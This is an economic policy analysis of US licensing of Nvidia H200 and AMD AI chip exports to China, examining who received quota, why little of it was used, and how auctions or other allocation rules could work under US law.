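The exporter must also show that making the chips will not take factory capacity away from US orders. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's permission to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. The laboratory that tests each shipment may check only a sample. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, which would take 28.3 hours in total to fill in, or 17 minutes each. Nvidia later said the review and licensing took more than half a year.

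### The 25% charge

The government collects the 25% as an import duty, not as a charge under the January rule. This avoids some of the legal doubts about charging for exports. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the H200, and only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. Nvidia must therefore bring the chips into the country and pay the duty before sending them to China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. On a chip worth $25,000, the duty is $6,250.

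The duty gives the government part of any quota rent, but it does little to direct chips to the firms that value them most. Every buyer pays the same rate, so a firm can't use the duty to outbid another. The amount also depends on the chip's price, so if the permission to import it doubled in value and Nvidia kept its price the same, the government would collect nothing more.

### Who received the licences

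Exporters asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, in 21 licences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names the buyers for nine of the licences.

| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Share of all approvals |
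|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games, cloud | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17% |
| ByteDance | Video apps, including TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud | 75,000 | 0 | 9% |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 0 | 75,000 | 9% |
| Kuaishou | Video apps | 0 | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | Search, cloud | 43,000 | 0 | 5% |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | 0 | 0.5% |

The other 12 licences covered 307,868 chips, an average of about 25,700 each. Seven of the nine licences in the table were for exactly 75,000 chips, and those seven made up 60% of all the chips BIS approved. US officials had discussed a cap of that size in March, and BIS seems to have adopted it. The Financial Times later reported a ceiling of 100,000 per company, but the licences support the lower figure. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* could not reconcile the 100,000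 figure with earlier reports.

BIS kept approving buyers after May, so 879,868 is not the final total. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had received permission by mid-July.

### A ceiling that applied to each licence

Under the proposed cap that Bloomberg reported in March, AMD's chips would count towards the same 75,000 limit as Nvidia's. Yet Tencent and ByteDance each ended up with 150,000 chips. Nvidia's licences were for Tencent Technology and Beijing Bytedance Technology. AMD's were for two wholly owned subsidiaries, Tencent's Oriental Power Holdings and ByteDance's Beijing Zitiao Network Technology.

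Officials may have dropped the combined cap on purpose, perhaps to let AMD compete for the largest customers. Or they may have reviewed each application separately and never added up the quantities. A firm that can obtain two licences can exceed a ceiling that applies to each licence separately. If BIS had applied the ceiling to each parent company across both makers, it could have allocated the extra 150,000 chips to two more buyers at the full 75,000, or to 37 buyers of BYD's size.

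Some firms could take more advantage of this than others. Software tuned for Nvidia's chips needs work before it runs well on AMD's, so a second licence is worth most to a company with enough engineers to support both kinds of chip.

The 50% limit may also have affected the two makers differently. AMD's four licences in the table add up to 300,000 chips. AMD could ship them all only if US customers had received at least 600,000 MI325Xs by the time it applied, which is a lot for a company that sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Otherwise, part of its quota was permanently unusable. Nvidia's licences covered at most about 580,000 chips, well below its estimated limit of 1 million, so the limit on total exports probably didn't force BIS to turn down any H200 applicants. BIS instead rationed H200s through the ceiling per licence and the security review.

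### Large requests and small ones

Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the 950,000 chips it wanted, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. An equal percentage cut, like the EU's, would have divided the same total so that each firm got the same share of its request.

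| Buyer | Requested | Approved | With an equal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 950,000 | 75,000 | 243,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 11,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The ceiling protected small buyers, whose orders might have become too small to be useful under an equal cut. It came too late to discourage at least one large request. J News Network reported that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025, well before the March discussions, to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. That report conflicts with ServerNews, which counts Tencent among the buyers whose requests BIS met in full. A smaller application may have replaced the first one, but Tencent's approval rate is uncertain.

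A flat ceiling also doesn't depend on how a firm would use the chips. DiDi received as many as Alibaba, although Alibaba rents computing power to other companies, so it could have served many more users. A ceiling based on working electrical capacity would have given the two firms different limits.

Press reports named no young AI developers among the recipients. DeepSeek, the best-known such developer in China, appeared in July on the Chinese government's shortlist of possible buyers, according to Zafar. A developer without a licence might rent H200s from Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu, but the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users when it applies. A start-up that became a cloud customer later would not be on that list.

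### Why few of the chips shipped

BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China, and in early May Senator Chris Coons wrote to ask him how many BIS had licensed and how many had shipped, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). By mid-May about ten Chinese firms had US permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. The immediate reason was that the Chinese government had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

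By January, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, more than Nvidia could supply, according to a Reuters report summarised by The Decoder. But the Chinese government also wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic chip makers, and had discussed making firms buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones. Beijing, like Washington, put large firms first, giving its first import approvals, for some 400,000 H200s, to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The conditions were so restrictive that the buyers were not turning the approvals into orders. MERICS, a German research institute on China, observed that smaller companies were being drawn towards domestic suppliers.

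By July the Chinese government was reconsidering. Analysts told The Star (*Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200*, 2026) that it hoped to ease a shortage of training chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

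Larger deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that both companies had to keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland. The government directed those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Mainland engineers can use them remotely.

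Hong Kong's data centres have little room for the chips. Their installed capacity is about 581 megawatts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. If an eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, 580,000 chips would need about 725 megawatts before cooling, which exceeds that capacity. Tencent's 75,000 Nvidia chips would use about a sixth of it.

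In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200s and related products sold in China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The same week, during a political dispute in Washington over its dealings with China, the company said it had stopped shipping H200s to the country.

### How much of the quota firms used

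We can roughly estimate the fill rate from Nvidia's revenue by assuming a price per chip. Particle News' *US clears Nvidia H200 sales to Chinese tech giants* (2026) put the revenue from the first approvals at $15 billion to $20 billion. If ten buyers each bought 75,000 chips, that would be $20,000 to $27,000 a chip. The table uses $25,000 as its central case.

| Assumed price | Chips sold in the quarter | Share of Nvidia's licensed chips | Share of all licensed chips |
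|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 21% | 14% |
| $25,000 | 96,000 | 17% | 11% |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 14% | 9% |

The third column assumes that Nvidia's licences covered 580,000 chips, the most they could have covered. The last column assumes that AMD shipped nothing.

Including the previous quarter's sales would raise these figures. ServerNews reported that H200 sales to China made up 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter and 1% in the one before. The 2.2% share implies data-centre revenue of about $109 billion in the latest quarter. If revenue was no higher in the previous quarter, H200 sales to China in that quarter were at most $1.1 billion, or 44,000 chips, which would bring Nvidia's fill rate to at most 24%.

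Reports of deliveries suggest a lower figure. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. If there were five such companies, they would have received 50,000 chips, or 9% of the chips Nvidia was licensed to sell. Nvidia's revenue may include other equipment, and some of the sales may fall under licences that BIS issued after May. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of Nvidia's fill rate, between 10% and 25%.

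EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, an estimate that doesn't match Nvidia's reported sales. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times those sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet sold most of them or the estimate is much too high, and even if it is right, the chips were idle.

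### What caused the unused quota

Skully's price test suggests unmet demand. EconoTimes reported that a Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each for two H200s. Importing a $25,000 chip costs about $31,000 if the buyer bears the whole duty. Small orders cost more per chip than bulk orders, and this is only one sale. Still, a price twice the import cost is hard to explain unless firms wanted more chips than they could get.

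The unused quota was therefore underfill, but the way BIS divided the chips probably caused very little of it. Until summer, almost no chips reached any buyer, whatever its size and whichever maker held the licence. If BIS had auctioned the same 879,868 chips or divided them by past purchases, buyers would still have had to wait for the Chinese government. When deliveries began, Tencent and ByteDance received about 10,000 H200s each against licences for 75,000. Moving quota from other firms to these favoured buyers would not have increased shipments, because even they had most of their own quota left.

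That could have changed if China had let some buyers import the chips but not others. BIS issued licences for named buyers, and the January rule has no procedure for reassigning unused amounts. If Alibaba had used up its 75,000 chips while DiDi's went unused, Alibaba would have needed a new licence to buy more, and the ceiling itself would have caused some of the underfill.

US policy also had some effect. The duty made each chip more expensive, and the review took months, although the delay probably prevented few sales while China was refusing imports. Nvidia's halt in November ended shipments just as they were growing.

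Each sale required both a US export licence and a Chinese import licence. The Chinese licence was much harder to obtain, so most of the gap between $31,000 and $64,000 would have gone to whoever held it, or to a reseller. Firms therefore had more reason to lobby in Beijing than in Washington. Nvidia has disclosed over $12 million of US federal lobbying on AI, chip exports and related subjects, according to Barchart's *Nvidia's China AI chip sales remain frozen*. That is small compared with $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter, and much of the lobbying money presumably went towards getting the trade permitted at all. No comparable figure exists for Chinese firms' spending on winning import approvals.

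### Security objections and the replies

Critics objected mainly to the firms BIS approved. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received licences for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". He described the chips as shipped, although the records cover only approvals.

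The timing weakens part of the objection. ServerNews reported that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in February, withdrew that version, and listed them again in June, so they were not on it when BIS issued their licences. Tencent, however, had been on the list since January 2025, and it received more chips than the other three combined. The January rule excludes military end users as export regulations define them, but it doesn't mention the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its own rule, although Congress might reasonably ask why two parts of the government used different tests.

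The objection about intermediaries is harder to answer. BIS approved New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200s into servers. The New York Times found that it had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called New Matrix and Maginfra, another firm in Nvidia's applications, suspected "smuggling fronts". Neither company answered CNBC's questions. The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". An assembler handles the chips before the approved buyer, so checking only the buyer would not have been enough. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

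The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. BIS said several agencies take part in its decisions and that Congress had received its denials as well as its approvals. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

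That ratio is weak evidence of careful screening. Exporters requested about 2.56 million more chips than BIS approved, and the cut to Alibaba's request accounts for 875,000 of these, or 34%. Alibaba passed the review, but the ceiling limited how many chips it could buy. The public figures don't separate security refusals from cuts to limit the quantity, so no one can tell from them whether the screening was strict or lax.

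## Auctions of quota rights

BIS licensed the same number of AMD chips for DiDi as Nvidia chips for Alibaba, without any measure of what either firm would earn with them. An auction provides a rough measure, because a firm that asks for more chips than it can use has to pay for them. It also raises revenue from money that firms might otherwise have spent on lobbying.

Even so, governments rarely auction quotas. Joerin and Lengwiler report that WTO members auctioned 42 of their 1,379 tariff-rate quotas in 2000, or about 3%. In 2023 Castalia still described such auctions as uncommon but gave no newer count. Joerin and Lengwiler suggest this may be because firms that already receive quota free don't want to start paying for it, and because governments worry that bidders in concentrated markets will collude.

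### Clearing one set of bids in two ways

A sealed-bid auction of a divisible quota has five steps:

1. The authority announces the amount for sale, who may bid and the deadline.
2. Each firm privately submits one or more bids, each with a price and a quantity.
3. The authority accepts bids from the highest price down until it has sold the whole quota. The price of the last bid it accepts is the cut-off price.
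4. If bids at the cut-off price ask for more than is left, the authority divides the remainder among them in proportion to their size.
5. The winners pay. Under a *uniform price*, they all pay the cut-off price. Under *pay-as-bid*, each pays the price it offered.

Suppose the authority offers the rights to 10,000 chips and five screened firms each submit one bid.

| Firm | Bid per chip | Chips wanted | Chips won | Payment, uniform price | Payment, pay-as-bid |
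|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | $80 million | $120 million |
| B | $26,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | $60 million | $78 million |
| C | $22,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $40 million | $44 million |
| D | $20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| E | $12,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14,000 | 10,000 | $200 million | $262 million |

The cut-off price is $20,000. Pay-as-bid would raise $62 million more if firms bid the same under both rules, but they won't. If firm A expects a cut-off of about $20,000, it will bid $21,000 under pay-as-bid and save $36 million. If every firm does this, revenue falls back towards $200 million.

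A pay-as-bid auction rewards firms for guessing the cut-off price well, and a large firm with staff who follow the market will probably guess better than a newcomer. Under a uniform price, a small firm can bid what the chips are worth to it, since its own bid is unlikely to affect the price.

### How bidders hold the price down

A large firm can lower the price by asking for fewer chips than it wants, without breaking any rule or talking to another bidder. Assume that each firm's bid in the table is what a chip is worth to it. Under a uniform price, firm A then gains $10,000 on each of its 4,000 chips, or $40 million. If A asks for only 2,990 chips, firms A to D together ask for 9,990, so the last ten go to firm E and the cut-off price falls to $12,000. A now gains $18,000 on each chip, or about $54 million. The authority's revenue falls from $200 million to $120 million, and D gets 1,000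 chips that A valued more highly.

Several firms can lower the price further by acting together. Suppose an authority auctions rights to 10,000 chips, and five firms could each use 4,000 and value the rights at $30,000 per chip. Each firm bids $30,000 for 1,999 chips and $1,000 for any more. The high bids cover 9,995 chips, so the authority sells the last five at $1,000, which sets the price for all 10,000. The firms pay $10 million for rights worth $300 million to them.

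A firm gains very little by departing from this pattern. It could buy about four extra chips cheaply, but to win more it would have to displace its rivals' $30,000 bids, which would raise the price of every chip it won to $30,000. The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that uniform-price auctions can settle at arbitrarily low prices in this way. The firms don't need an explicit agreement, though one would help.

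The scheme works because the firms never pay their high bids. Under pay-as-bid, they would owe $30,000 on each of the first 1,999 chips. In a 1993 analysis, Back and Zender found pay-as-bid less vulnerable for this reason.

Under a uniform price, the authority can also defeat the scheme by deciding how much to sell after seeing the bids. If it withholds five chips in the last example, the cut-off price rises from $1,000 to $30,000 and revenue rises from $10 million to almost $300 million. In the first example, withholding the ten chips meant for firm E restores the $20,000 price. Firm A then gains only $30 million, less than if it had asked for all the chips it wanted. Firms that expect this response have little reason to try the scheme.

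Real bidders would spread their low bids over more chips, so the authority would have to withhold more than five or ten. Joerin and Lengwiler acknowledge that a government can't reduce a farm quota at will, because it has promised its trading partners a certain amount of access. A chip cap normally carries no such promise, so withholding suits chips better than farm goods. Officials could misuse it just to raise more money, but a published limit, such as 10% of the quota, would restrain them. Joerin and Lengwiler also propose frequent sales of rights with overlapping terms, so that a small sale in one round doesn't cause a shortage.

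### Evidence from government bond sales

Governments sell bonds in much the same way, so bond auctions offer some evidence on these formats. Joerin and Lengwiler describe experiments with students and professional bond traders in which uniform-price auctions raised more revenue than pay-as-bid auctions, contrary to Back and Zender's prediction. Auctions that let the seller vary the quantity raised at least as much as the uniform-price auctions, but their advantage was not clear. Studies of real sales of bonds, gold and foreign currency give conflicting results on whether uniform-price or pay-as-bid auctions raise more.

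The Swiss and Finnish treasuries both decide how much to sell after seeing the bids, and researchers found no sign of artificially low prices in either country. Finland is the closer parallel to chips because only five to ten dealers could bid there and they met repeatedly, which should have made collusion easier. In Switzerland, two banks usually bought between two thirds and three quarters of each issue, but about 400 institutions were entitled to bid and could have stepped in if profits had been large.

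Bond auctions are easier to police than auctions of chip rights would be, because bonds trade in a market before and after the sale. A treasury can compare the auction's cut-off price with the market price to see whether bidders got a bargain. A chip authority would have only rough estimates of what a right is worth, at least in the first few auctions.

A single bidder may also try to corner the market. In May 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers gained control of 94% of an issue of two-year US Treasury notes, then made large profits from traders who had promised to deliver notes they didn't yet own. Limiting each bidder's share is the obvious protection.

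### The Swiss wine and ham auctions

Switzerland began auctioning its white wine quota after the race of January 1996. Anyone resident in the country could submit a sealed bid.

| | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quota (hectolitres) | 160,000 | 190,000 |
| Average bid per hectolitre | 89 francs | 33 francs |
| Lowest accepted bid per hectolitre | 51 francs | 18 francs |

These bids imply revenue of 8 to 14 million francs in 1997, depending on whether winners paid the cut-off price or their own bids, and 3 to 6 million in 2000. Import rights became less valuable because the government had enlarged the quota by almost a fifth and Swiss consumers were starting to drink less wine but of better quality, so the auction itself probably didn't cause the fall in revenue.

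Officials learned from the auctions how much the import rights were worth. That value had been hidden in importers' profits when the government allocated the quota by past import shares and, later, first come, first served. Low bids showed that the separate white wine quota had little effect, so the government ended it. Such prices would also help a chip authority, which now has to guess the value of export rights from the prices of smuggled servers.

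Joerin and Lengwiler also credit the published bids with winning public support, because consumers could see that the quota, rather than the bids, made wine expensive. When firms bid for a fixed quantity, the price buyers will pay for that quantity stays the same, so the bids come out of the importers' profit. The same should apply to cloud services, as long as the auction doesn't change how much computing power firms offer to customers.

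Joerin and Lengwiler found no evidence of collusion in the Swiss wine auctions, but Switzerland had about 500 white wine importers in 1998, and the four largest brought in only 17% of the total. By contrast, the four largest recipients in BIS's record of licences for China accounted for 51% of the chips approved. The wine auctions are therefore weak evidence that chip buyers would compete. Joerin and Lengwiler proposed the variable-quantity format for Swiss meat, where a few organisations handled most of the imports, but nobody had tried it on meat when they wrote.

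The 1999 auction of the Parma ham quota used a uniform price, and each bidder could submit up to three bids and win no more than 15% of the total. The cut-off price was 632 francs per 100 kilograms. Established importers outbid retailers, and Joerin and Lengwiler attribute this to the importers' expertise in buying ham in Italy. They argue that the threat of losing to the retailers nevertheless stopped the importers from bidding less.

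Established firms also keep their quota under historical allocation, but here they had to outbid challengers for it. They may have won because they were the best users of the quota, or because they paid extra to keep retailers out of the business. The bids alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Auctions of rice exports to Colombia

Chip quotas would operate on the exporting side. The American rice industry has run auctions on that side since 2012, though Castalia thought they were probably impractical. In 2012, a trade agreement let 79,000 tons of US rice into Colombia duty-free, while further shipments faced an 80% tariff. Rice groups from both countries set up a company, COL-RICE, to sell the duty-free rights.

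The International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate Of Review* (2012) sets out rules for auctioning quota certificates. Anyone with a legal address in the United States may bid, and winners pay what they bid. Each bidder puts up security of $50,000 or the full value of its bid, whichever is less, and loses it if it wins but fails to pay within five business days. Winners may resell their certificates but must announce the sale online at least three business days in advance.

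Associations of rice millers and merchants are members of COL-RICE, and firms in those trades may also bid. To keep them from influencing the result, an outside administrator chooses the winners and keeps the bids secret. It then publishes the total sold, the average price and the lowest winning price. According to a Federal Register notice, a certificate of this kind also protects its members from antitrust suits over the conduct it covers. Without it, competitors who ran a joint auction might fear prosecution as a cartel.

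Winnan reports in *Columbia market to provide stable exports for U.S. rice* that exporters paid an average of $91.33 a ton in the first auction, or $7.2 million in total. After costs, half the money goes to rice research boards in six American states and half to Colombia's rice growers' federation.

Prices then rose. USA Rice's *End in Sight for Colombia’s Restrictions on U.S. Paddy* (2017) reports that the research boards received more than $13 million in 2016. If that was half the proceeds from the year's quota of about 94,000 tons, exporters paid at least $276 a ton. US rice sold to Colombia for about $416 a ton that year, and the duty without a certificate would have been about $333 a ton. Exporters were apparently paying more than four fifths of the duty they saved. This fits Skully's prediction that bidders will pay close to the full rent, although some of the 2016 payments may have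 come from earlier auctions. The price may have been lower in 2012 because exporters had no earlier prices to go by and had to ship everything by the end of December.

By 2020 the auctions had raised more than $86 million for American rice research and the same amount for Colombian growers, according to USA Rice's *Colombian Farmers Get Rice Advice from Dr. Steve Linscombe* (2021). In Louisiana the money paid for research station improvements and a $1 million endowed chair (LSU AgCenter, 2018). Sharing the proceeds gives an industry a reason to accept an auction, but it also gives the recipients a reason to defend the quota that funds them.

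COL-RICE sold the whole quota every year until 2021, when it sold only 7,480 of 117,402 tons, according to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *Colombia Rice TRQ Unfilled for the First Time*. Colombian farmers had harvested a record crop, nearly a third larger than the year before, and domestic prices had fallen. Peru and Ecuador were also selling more rice to Colombia under their own agreements. Few exporters could have used the unsold quota profitably, so most of it was not underfill.

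But a minimum price can cause underfill. In a notice in the Journal of Commerce's *Classifieds & Marketplace*, COL-RICE offered 22,585 tons on 1 October 2026 at no less than $30 a ton. If the right to ship a ton is worth only $20, nobody will pay $30 for it, and a profitable shipment won't take place. COL-RICE sets the minimum to cover its costs, so a chip authority that did the same would need only a very low one.

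Selling a right doesn't ensure that the buyer uses it either. The firm's payment is spent whether or not it ships, so it will ship only if shipping is more profitable than reselling the right or letting it lapse. An earlier American auction of rice quota for the EU dealt with this by requiring a 5% bond. According to a January 1997 notice, the administrator released the bond only when the exporter proved that it had shipped the rice. COL-RICE's security guarantees only that bidders pay.

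### Paying to keep rivals out

The usual case for auctions assumes that the firm willing to pay the most will make the best use of the quota. This assumption is less reliable for AI compute than for a good like wine, which an importer buys to resell. Cloud operators use the equipment to compete with each other, so an operator's bid can include the value of keeping that equipment from its rivals.

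Suppose one cloud operator serves a country and earns $100 million a year. A block of chips would let a second operator enter, after which each would earn $40 million. The second operator will pay up to $40 million a year for the chips. The first will pay up to $60 million, the amount it would lose if the second entered. The first will win the auction even if it has no use for the chips, and customers will pay more than they would with two operators.

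Spencer asks, in the title of a 1997 article on quota licences for imported capital equipment cited by Boughner and colleagues, whether bureaucrats could ever do better than the market. In this example they could, by giving the block to the newcomer. But the established operator would also be willing to spend up to $60 million on lobbying them. Under the contest formula used earlier, it would win 60% of the time, and the two firms would together waste $24 million on lobbying. The newcomer would have a 40% chance, compared with none in an auction. Officials therefore do better than an auction only if they can recognise the public benefit of a second operator and are hard to influence.

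An authority can usually do better by changing the auction. If it sells two blocks, each large enough for a newcomer, the established operator has to win both to keep newcomers out. It must outbid a newcomer's $40 million for each block, so it would pay $80 million to avoid a loss of $60 million. A limit on each bidder's share works the same way, as long as it covers all of a firm's affiliates. The limit is less effective in a small country where one block is the least any firm can use.

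### Firms without cash

A start-up may also lose the auction because it can't raise the money. At the cut-off price of $20,000 in the first example, the rights to 1,000 chips cost $20 million. The chips themselves, at $25,000 each, cost another $25 million. A large cloud operator can pay $45 million out of its profits or borrow it cheaply. A start-up may have to sell shares on poor terms, even if it expects to earn just as much from each chip.

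Queues and deposits also favour firms with money, but an auction makes the start-up's problem worse because only an auction charges the full value of the right.

The authority can reduce the problem by letting winners pay as the chips arrive, so that a firm owes nothing until it can begin to earn from its purchase. Firms might then bid high and walk away if chip prices fall, so each would still need to post some security. COL-RICE requires $50,000 or the value of the bid, whichever is less. A small firm can easily meet that requirement, but it would hardly deter a firm that had bid $80 million from walking away. A fixed percentage of the bid would suit chips better. A developer that loses the auction can also rent chips from a winner, though this helps only if the winners compete for customers.

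### When one company makes the chips

Krishna's *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (1990) raises a different problem for auctions. A monopoly supplier can raise its price until the right to buy the good is worth little.

Suppose Nvidia charges $25,000 for a chip and the quota is small enough that the last buyer to get one would pay up to $55,000. A quota right is then worth $30,000. If Nvidia raises its price to $55,000, buyers will still take the whole quota, but nobody will pay anything for the right. On 50,000 chips, $1.5 billion that would have gone to the government goes to Nvidia instead. Nvidia could even wait to raise its price until after the auction, when the winners have rights they can't use without its chips, and bidders who expect this will bid very little.

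The result depends on Nvidia being able to charge more in the capped market than elsewhere. Buyers can undermine this price difference by ordering chips in a cheaper country and reselling them, but export licences for named buyers prevent that, which makes it easier for Nvidia to take the rent.

Competition between chipmakers reduces each one's bargaining power. If a right covers a given amount of TPP from any approved maker, its holder can get quotes from both Nvidia and AMD. Each of BIS's 2026 licences covered only one maker's chips, so a buyer couldn't use a licence for Nvidia's chips to order from AMD. A right that covers any approved maker would help less where a developer's software runs well only on Nvidia's chips.

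The authority can also set a minimum price for the right, which guarantees the government part of the rent. With a minimum of $10,000, Nvidia can charge no more than $45,000 if it wants to sell the whole quota. If it charges $50,000, it will lose sales because some buyers will drop out. A minimum set too high would leave chips unsold. Alternatively, the licence could require the maker to charge no more than it charges American customers. That would leave more of the rent for the auction to collect, although a maker could get around the limit by bundling the chips with expensive servers or support.

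How much this matters depends on the government's aims. If Nvidia charges everyone $55,000, the chips still go to the firms that will pay most for them, as they would in an auction. A government that mainly wants the chips put to good use therefore loses little, but one that wants revenue, or wants to keep Nvidia from profiting from the cap, loses a great deal. If Nvidia instead keeps its price low and chooses among its customers, it decides which firms can use their rights, so the rights will be worth more to the firms it treats well.

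### Charging for export rights under US law

In the United States, the Constitution and an Act of Congress are both obstacles to auctioning export licences. The Constitution's Export Clause, as the Cato Institute quotes it, forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Export Control Reform Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, prohibits any fee for submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. Congress could repeal the ban on fees, but removing the Export Clause would require a constitutional amendment.

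The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters a user fee as payment for a service. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*, in 1998 the Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it looked like a tax. The charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the port. An auction price has a similar weakness because it depends on what permission to export is worth, not on what BIS spends reviewing an application.

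The legal objections to the government's earlier plan to take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's China revenue would probably also apply to a winning bid. In Fortune (2025), the law professor Jensen rejected the idea that the revenue share could count as a user fee and saw no way to characterise it except as a tax. Lawfare argues that a share of revenue is also a "fee" under the Export Control Reform Act. A government lawyer might reply that nobody has to bid, and that governments sell radio frequencies in the same way, but the right to export is valuable only because the government forbids exports without it.

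The government collects its present 25% charge on chips for China when they enter the United States. It does so under Section 232, a law that lets the President restrict imports on national security grounds (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*). The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging licence fees on imports (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In principle, then, the government could auction permission to import China-bound chips and issue the export licences for free.

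Such an auction would have the same weaknesses as the 25% charge. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, points out that the same chips pay no duty if they stay in the United States, and that the country has no H200 production to protect. A judge could conclude that the import charge is really an export tax. IAPS, a think tank, doubts in its memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the existing arrangement would survive in court, but thinks Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue because they benefit from it. A buyer that had paid $80 million at auction and already had its chips might be more willing to sue, in the hope of a refund. The method would also fail for any chip made in the United States.

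The main designs differ in how exposed they are to the two rules. No court has ruled on any of them for chips, so these assessments of exposure are estimates.

| Design | Export Clause | Bar on licence fees |
|---|---|---|
| BIS auctions export licences | Probably breaks it | Probably breaks it |
| The government auctions permission to import chips bound for China | Avoids it in form, but a court may look at the purpose | Probably complies if the export licence is free |
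| An industry body auctions shares of the quota | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| BIS gives rights away and holders may resell them | Probably complies | Probably complies if BIS charges nothing to approve a transfer |
| The destination government auctions its own import permissions | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The rice auctions give only limited support for an industry-run sale. COL-RICE sells relief from a Colombian tariff, and an exporter without a certificate can still ship rice lawfully if the buyer pays the duty. The US government, by contrast, bars a chip exporter from shipping at all without a licence. If BIS licensed only firms that had paid an industry body, a court could well treat that body as collecting the money for the government.

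Giving rights away and allowing resale is safer, because any payment is between private firms. Resale can move chips to the firms that value them most, as an auction would. But the first holders keep the rent, so firms would compete for the free rights by whatever means the allocation rule rewards. A lottery among screened firms, with equal shares and a limit on how much each may accumulate, would leave them little to lobby for except admission to the lottery.

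An auction by the destination government avoids both American rules and resembles the Swiss auctions more than the Colombian ones. Under a country total like that of the AI Diffusion Rule, a government could sell shares of its 790 million TPP to local firms while BIS issued the licences free. At $20,000 a chip, the rights to 50,000 chips would raise $1 billion, which the government could spend on computing power for universities or on electricity supply. The United States would receive none of this money. The two governments would have to agree on the list of bidders before the sale, or a firm could win, pay and then fail BIS's screening.

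## Rules that keep a quota used and open to new firms

However a government allocates quota rights, some holders will turn out not to need theirs, and some firms that got none could have used them. Governments can let holders trade or return quota, penalise those that leave it idle, reserve some for newcomers and limit what one corporate group may hold. New Zealand and Australia have tried all of these rules on meat exports. Each has drawbacks, and firms have found or could find ways round most of the rules.

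### What fill rates show

Beckman, Gale and Lee (2021), in *Agricultural Market Access Under Tariff-Rate Quotas*, put the average fill rate of WTO members' farm quotas at 56% for 2014 to 2016. But from 2006 to 2015, only 6% of quotas had fill rates between 40% and 60%, while 36% had rates of 20% or less and 40% had rates above 80%.

Most of the unused quota reflected weak demand. Beckman and colleagues applied a version of Skully's price test to 249 quotas, using

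(domestic price − world price) / world price − in-quota tariff

If the price test gives a result above zero, firms could have imported more at a profit. Importers used less than 65% of the quota in 59% of cases. In most of these, the result was zero or less, so there was no unmet demand. In the rest, which made up 13% of all quotas, importing looked profitable but much of the quota still went unused. The test could not separate the effect of the quota rules from that of other barriers, such as food-safety requirements.

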